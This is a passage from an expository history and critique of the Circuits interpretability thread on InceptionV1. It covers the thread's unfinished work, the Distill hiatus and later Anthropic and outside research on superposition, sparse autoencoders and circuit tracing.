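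The explanation predicts this result, since a neuron that combines two cases should miss one when it loses the input for that case. But Olah reported it in a single line, without error rates or a comparison with left-facing animals, so it is unclear how selective the damage was. The direct routes should have limited the damage somewhat. The edit also does not test the inhibition between the pathways, the most surprising part of the account. To test that, the team would have had to remove the negative weights between the pathways and see whether the neurons became worse at telling left from right.

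### The later layers and other unfinished work

*Zoom In* also promised broad overviews of all the features the team believed it understood. One appeared, covering the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, but none followed for the remaining 9,000 or so.

The team had studied many of these later neurons. Olah estimated that about 3,000 neurons were well understood, including roughly 80% of early vision, or about 845 neurons. That leaves more than 2,100 in later layers, nearly a quarter of the neurons there. Outsiders cannot check the estimate without a published catalogue of those neurons. By April 2021, the team had not finished cataloguing even the next layer, mixed4a. *Branch Specialization* could not quantify how strongly one of that layer's branches specialized, because the team had no full taxonomy of the layer.

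Olah presented the 3,000 neurons as a step towards fully understanding a neural network. He wrote that no human understood any non-trivial network, and he challenged the field to fully understand just one, with InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate. The meaning of "fully" was an open question in the slides.

A gap in the methods also remained. To see how a neuron affects another one two layers later, the team often used "expanded weights", which multiply the weights along each path between them and add up the products:

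w(a → c) = Σ w(a → b) · w(b → c),

where the sum runs over the neurons b in between. This ignores the ReLU, which can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose a neuron for fine texture excites one high-low frequency detector with weight 1 and inhibits another, facing the opposite way, with weight −1, and that a boundary detector adds the outputs of both. The expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that fine texture has no effect on the boundary detector. In the actual network, the ReLU sets the inhibited detector to zero while the excited one still fires, so the boundary detector does respond.

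*Visualizing Weights* describes this failure and lists some remedies. A researcher could calculate the strongest excitation that one neuron can cause in another, measure the influence on a particular image, or look for the main patterns of influence over many images. The paper leaves these methods to "a future article", which was not one of the two that followed. *Weight Banding* likewise ends with follow-up experiments that Petrov and colleagues had discussed but not run.

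*Zoom In* also anticipated articles by Stefan Sietzen, an early participant in the Slack channel who had developed many of the team's ideas further. Sietzen later commented on drafts of several articles but is not an author of any of the nine. Olah's slides mention unpublished work by Gabriel Goh on finding the "diffs" between two networks. If universality held only partly, researchers could have used these diffs to study only what was new in each model and reuse what they already knew about the rest, instead of starting from scratch.

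The slides also mention "multiple unpublished drafts on circuits", without titles or authors. Some of these may have become the articles of 2021, and others may have appeared elsewhere in a different form, but the description is too brief to match them with later papers. Jacob Hilton's paper on when meaningful features form, related work that Olah described in the slides as forthcoming, appeared in Distill later in 2020 but outside the thread.

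### Why the articles stopped

Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus on 2 July and warned that it might extend the break indefinitely. Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the notice. They attributed the decision partly to burnout among the volunteer editors, who had spent 50 hours or more improving some of the early articles. Editors had to help authors and then decide whether to reject their work. As the editors tired, their reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal.

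The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had founded it so that interactive articles and visual explanations would count as real scientific publications. By 2021 they thought that open-minded institutions would respect such work wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would ignore it even in a journal. They saw the main obstacle to such work as the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required.

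Some critics saw articles by Distill's own editors as a sign of corruption, and the journal held back several that the editors considered valuable. These might have included work on circuits, since Olah was both an editor and the thread's leader, but the notice doesn't identify them.

The hiatus alone cannot explain why the thread ended. *Weight Banding*, the last article, came out almost three months before the hiatus, and the hiatus notice explicitly allowed published threads to continue. The thread's page still has a note to expect more articles. Distill's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now gives the journal's years of operation as 2016 to 2021 and describes the hiatus as indefinite.

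Meanwhile, the team was changing. The six people who wrote *Zoom In* all worked at OpenAI in March 2020. By the time of the CVPR slides, Olah listed Shan Carter among friends at other organizations. On 8 December 2020, the article on equivariance still listed Olah, Cammarata, Voss and Goh at OpenAI, but it gave no affiliation for Schubert. Three weeks later, OpenAI (2020) announced the departure of Dario Amodei, a vice president. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues, including Olah. Olah therefore moved after 8 December, in the months around Anthropic's founding.

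Carter also joined Anthropic, though not directly from OpenAI. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah and Carter both write as members of Anthropic's interpretability team, which then had 17 people. None of the thread's other seven authors signed a post in that update. The update doesn't list the whole team, so some of them may have joined, but it gives no evidence that the Circuits group moved to Anthropic together.

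Five of the nine articles appeared after OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, so the split certainly did not stop publication immediately. Much of what they reported was older research. Olah had shown the hand-set curve circuit in the CVPR slides seven months before *Curve Circuits* came out. Voss adapted *Visualizing Weights* from an explanatory document by Olah and wrote *Branch Specialization* from Olah's initial article.

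Most likely, the team used those months to publish work that was nearly ready, and nobody took on the rest once its members no longer worked together. The comparison across models and the dog-head article would both have needed substantial work, in a format that the editors found exhausting. This is an inference from the dates and the authors' descriptions of who did what, because neither the last articles nor the hiatus notice gives a reason for abandoning any particular piece.

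Olah continued the research at Anthropic, which kept the name "thread" but publishes the work on its own website. Distill's editors had recommended self-publishing for most articles. Anthropic's 2024 update includes results too minor for a paper, and the team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

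## How Anthropic and later studies judged the vision work

At Anthropic, Olah worked on polysemantic neurons, a problem the vision work had named but not solved. For the neuron in mixed4e that responds to both cats and cars, feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the neuron detects some subtle property cats and cars share.

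Such a neuron makes the weights around it ambiguous. Suppose that neuron a carries several features, the i-th with strength u_i, and that neuron b in the next layer carries several others, the j-th with strength v_j. The single weight w between the neurons then connects every pair of features, with an effective strength of

u_i · w · v_j.

In *Zoom In*'s example of 25 feature pairs, a large positive weight w may be useful for one pair and merely tolerable for the other 24, and we can't tell from w alone which pair it is useful for.

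### Why features share neurons

In InceptionV1, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top of its view with wheels at the bottom. The weights then spread this car signal over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. They showed it in one circuit and did not measure how common it was.

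Three features can share two neurons. If one neuron fires for poodles, another fires for dachshunds, and both fire for cars, their activations (n₁, n₂) are (1, 0) for a poodle, (0, 1) for a dachshund and (1, 1) for a car. A neuron in the next layer can detect cars by computing max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1), which is 1 for a car and 0 for either dog alone. Another can detect poodles with max(0, n₁ − n₂). The code fails when a poodle and a dachshund appear together, because their activations also add to (1, 1). Sharing therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

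Larger layers have far more room. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. To see why, pick N directions at random, giving each one n entries of either +1/√n or −1/√n. For any two of them, the probability that their dot product exceeds ε in size is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N²·exp(−nε²/2). This is at most 1 as long as

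N ≤ exp(nε²/4),

so some choice of N directions has no such pair. For the 480 neurons of mixed3b and ε = 0.3, which keeps every pair within 18 degrees of a right angle, the formula guarantees about 49,000 directions. A real layer has less room, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and because the small overlaps add up when many features are active at once.

### Anthropic's view of the vision work

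Anthropic's researchers first wrote about the thread in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to do for language models what the thread had tried to do for InceptionV1, but wrote that its approach "needs to be significantly rethought". Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain attention heads, which move information from one word to another and have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Their layers communicate through a "residual stream", a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Rotating the axes of this stream, and adjusting the weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a single axis to mean anything. InceptionV1's neurons are different because the ReLU acts on each one separately, so a similar rotation would change the network's behaviour.

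The residual stream also avoids the problem that made the thread's expanded weights unreliable. It has no ReLU, so the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights accurately describes their direct connection, apart from a normalization step. This let Elhage and colleagues work out how very small transformers use "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. But they had removed the MLP layers, the part of a transformer whose neurons most resemble InceptionV1's. Those layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the team had had little success finding interpretable neurons in them.

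Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had defined. In one experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When every feature was always active, each neuron represented one feature. When each feature was active 10% of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. Rare features seldom interfere with one another, so sharing neurons does little harm to the network's performance.

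This agrees with a pattern in InceptionV1, where the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth as features go from edges, which occur in almost every photograph, to rarer things like floppy ears. The agreement is only a check after the fact, and Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. But they firmly concluded that the thread's circuit analysis had been possible only because the weights it examined connected neurons with one meaning each, and that a general method would have to deal with superposition first.

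Superposition could account for part of the 45% of curve detector 3b:379's output that Cammarata's curve labels left unexplained, in addition to the labelling errors that the team suspected. Many neurons in the toy networks had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, and their weaker ones from a mixture. Neuron 3b:379 likewise responds to curves when it fires strongly, but what it responds to when it fires weakly is less clear.

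Elhage and colleagues also used curve detectors to help define a feature. They preferred to define it as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network reliably dedicates a neuron. Curve detectors qualified because they recur across sophisticated vision models. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular. *Zoom In* had presented universality as a claim that might be false, but it is partly true by definition if only properties that large networks reliably represent count as features.

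In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah explained which of the thread's findings he hoped to recover once superposition was solved. The first was feature families. A language model may have many millions of features, but people could still understand them if they vary along a few dimensions, as curve detectors vary with orientation, just as people can use a huge but well-organized database. He had some evidence for this, since colleagues had found language model neurons that each seemed to respond to a particular word in a particular language. He also expected universality to hold to some extent, so that each feature researchers identify would help them understand future models.

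He was less satisfied with branch specialization, which requires a network with built-in branches and breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition. He preferred the small experiment that had found a similar organization in the weights of an unbranched layer. He gave weight banding one sentence. Most of his examples came from vision because superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models, so in 2023 these findings were more hopes for language models than working tools.

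### From neurons to learned features

Anthropic considered two main ways of dealing with superposition. The first was to train networks without it. The team tried SoLU, an activation function meant to make models more interpretable, but Olah and Adam Jermyn wrote in Anthropic's April 2024 update that it had not been the right approach. The second was to leave the network unchanged and search for the directions that represent its features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) did this with a sparse autoencoder, which extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

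A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x and computes a much longer list of feature activations f, from which it reconstructs x:

f = max(0, W_e·x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d·f + b_d.

In the version that Anthropic described in April 2024, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i · ‖d_i‖,

where d_i, the i-th column of W_d, is the direction of feature i. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input. A larger λ produces sparser but less accurate descriptions.

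This changed the unit of analysis from the neuron to the learned direction. *Zoom In* had already defined features as directions, so the change affected the thread's practice more than its first claim. Olah revised the claim itself in Anthropic's July 2024 update. He separated the idea that each feature is a single direction from the idea that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Earlier papers had treated the two ideas as one. He considered the second much deeper and accepted that some features may have several dimensions. A curve's orientation varies continuously, so the ten curve detectors might be samples from one multidimensional feature instead of ten separate features.

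Autoencoders did not make image classifiers easy to explain. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues reported that they had first tried autoencoders on simple networks that recognize handwritten digits, expecting these to be easier than language models. They knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks do this. Olah had once proposed InceptionV1, a far larger network, as the first that researchers might understand completely.

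The thread's standard of evidence held up better. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that a young field should rely heavily on qualitative observation, since researchers don't yet know which quantities are worth measuring. In one example from their own work, summary statistics made a new way of training autoencoders look promising until the team inspected the features. They proposed to trust a qualitative result when it shows a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of the method. One of their examples was the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors, which they wrote clearly had some structure, even if people could argue over what it meant.

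This argument is convincing but limited. The arcs in those weights come from the trained network, not from an image optimizer, so the objections to feature visualization don't apply to them. Olah and Jermyn also point out that a striking enough pattern is real even if a researcher picked it from hundreds of dull ones. But a pattern picked this way reveals little about the rest of the network, and finding it doesn't establish what it computes. The hand-set weights are better evidence of what the curve detectors compute.

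By July 2024, Olah no longer considered superposition the main obstacle, although he thought autoencoders still missed most features. Anthropic had extracted 13 million features from one of its Claude models, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But the model also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there, which suggested that it had at least a hundred times as many features. Olah compared the rare features to dark matter. His colleague Tom Henighan had warned in April that the superposition hypothesis might well be false. Henighan compared it to the caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a fluid but helped Sadi Carnot found the theory of heat engines.

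Anthropic then returned to circuits, using learned features instead of neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method trains a replacement for the model's MLP layers, built from sparse features, and traces the connections between those features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated the method on the small model GPT-2. Its *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two versions of the replacement model. The full version uses only the reconstructed outputs, while the local version adds back the reconstruction error to preserve the original outputs. In both versions, researchers read the connections of a substitute, which may not compute things the same way as the original model. Cammarata's team did not have this problem because it read the weights of InceptionV1 itself.

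### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied the new tools to the old network, training autoencoders on its five layers of early vision. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favouring those with large activations because most positions show little but background. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs and were trained on 5 billion activations. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5×5 convolutions, where the thread had found all the curve-related neurons.

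Gorton then repeated the thread's test with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The missing detectors existed as combinations of neurons. This agrees with the original team's suspicion that neurons responding to two orientations were partly responsible for the gaps. One of these "double curve" neurons split mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger sparsity penalty. The double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger. This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove that the network itself treats the two curves separately, because the penalty also influences which features an autoencoder learns.

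The autoencoders also split a neuron that seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. A neuron in the second layer that the Circuits researchers had been unable to categorize turned out to contribute to several features, including brightness gradients and colour contrasts. Gorton presented these as examples and did not measure how often autoencoders improve on neurons. Gorton also found that the copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a feature visualization library, had small errors that significantly changed the network's behaviour, and corrected them before comparing results with the thread's.

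Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch, but a later experiment with autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b found many features spread across several. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and some features had almost none there. Curve detectors were disproportionately common among the features concentrated in that branch, as *Branch Specialization* would predict. The thread was therefore right about the curves, but the branches are less self-contained than its neuron counts suggested.

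Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued into the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, where the thread had never finished its catalogue. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activity. Bozoukov set k to 32, used sixteen times as many features as neurons, and trained each autoencoder on about a billion activations. Because of Gorton's finding, Bozoukov trained on whole layers.

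In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch seemed to specialize in complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had guessed. In mixed4b, many of its features detected animals in particular poses or positions, and by mixed4d and mixed4e they were specific to species. Colour features were concentrated in a 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit by deleting the activations most related to a feature and finding what changed most in the next layer. Features for animals facing left and right led to a more general animal feature, which led to features for white fur and dogs' legs. This resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah's team never published in full, but Bozoukov did not test whether the left and right features inhibit each other.

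The evidence for specialization in these layers is weaker than it looks. Bozoukov called the general animal feature specialized because around 40% of its "total norm" came from neurons in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the 512 neurons in mixed4c. If the norm is the ordinary length of a vector, a feature spread evenly over the whole layer would already score √(64/512), or about 35%. If it is a simple sum of weights, the even share would be 12.5%, and 40% would be impressive. Bozoukov did not specify which norm was used, and gave examples of a trend rather than a full taxonomy. Neither Bozoukov nor Gorton decomposed the cat-and-car neuron, the original example of the problem.

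### Doubts about scale and usefulness

Even with cleaner features, a method that examines small parts may never explain a large model. Olah's main answer was that families and other regularities would organize the features. He also accepted that AI systems might have to do much of the work, but he worried about relying on one model to audit another.

A narrower concern is that circuits found in a small model may not exist in a larger one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that findings about language-model circuits can remain informative for larger models and longer training. The nodes in these circuits were whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are much coarser units than the thread's neurons. The researchers hoped to see the result confirmed for more complex circuits and for features from autoencoders. The result makes small models more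 useful as a guide to large ones, but it doesn't reduce the work of explaining everything in a large model.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the latest seemed harder, so the thread may have studied an unusually readable network. The result also counts against the hope in *Toy Models of Superposition* that larger networks would give each feature its own neuron, at least for the sizes tested. It doesn't count against learned features, because the study tested only the networks' own units.

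In the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, critics of bottom-up reverse engineering urged researchers to prioritize projects with immediate uses. Olah argued for starting at the bottom because researchers who start from a plausible hypothesis easily find false support for it. In an image classifier, for example, the layer before the first dog-head detector already contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A simple classifier trained on that layer can combine them to recognize dog heads, so researchers may wrongly conclude that the layer already has a dog-head detector. This is a good reason to check high-level claims against circuits, but it doesn't show that checking them is worth the effort.

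Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who had worked on sparse autoencoders for language models, pointed out that it is unclear how well the method works because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare the learned ones with. InceptionV1's early layers offer a partial substitute. Gorton's autoencoder recovered curve detectors that Cammarata's team had already tested in other ways, and drawn curves provided an independent check on the detectors it newly found. Bozoukov had no comparable reference for the animal features in later layers, and relied on feature visualizations and example photographs to interpret them.
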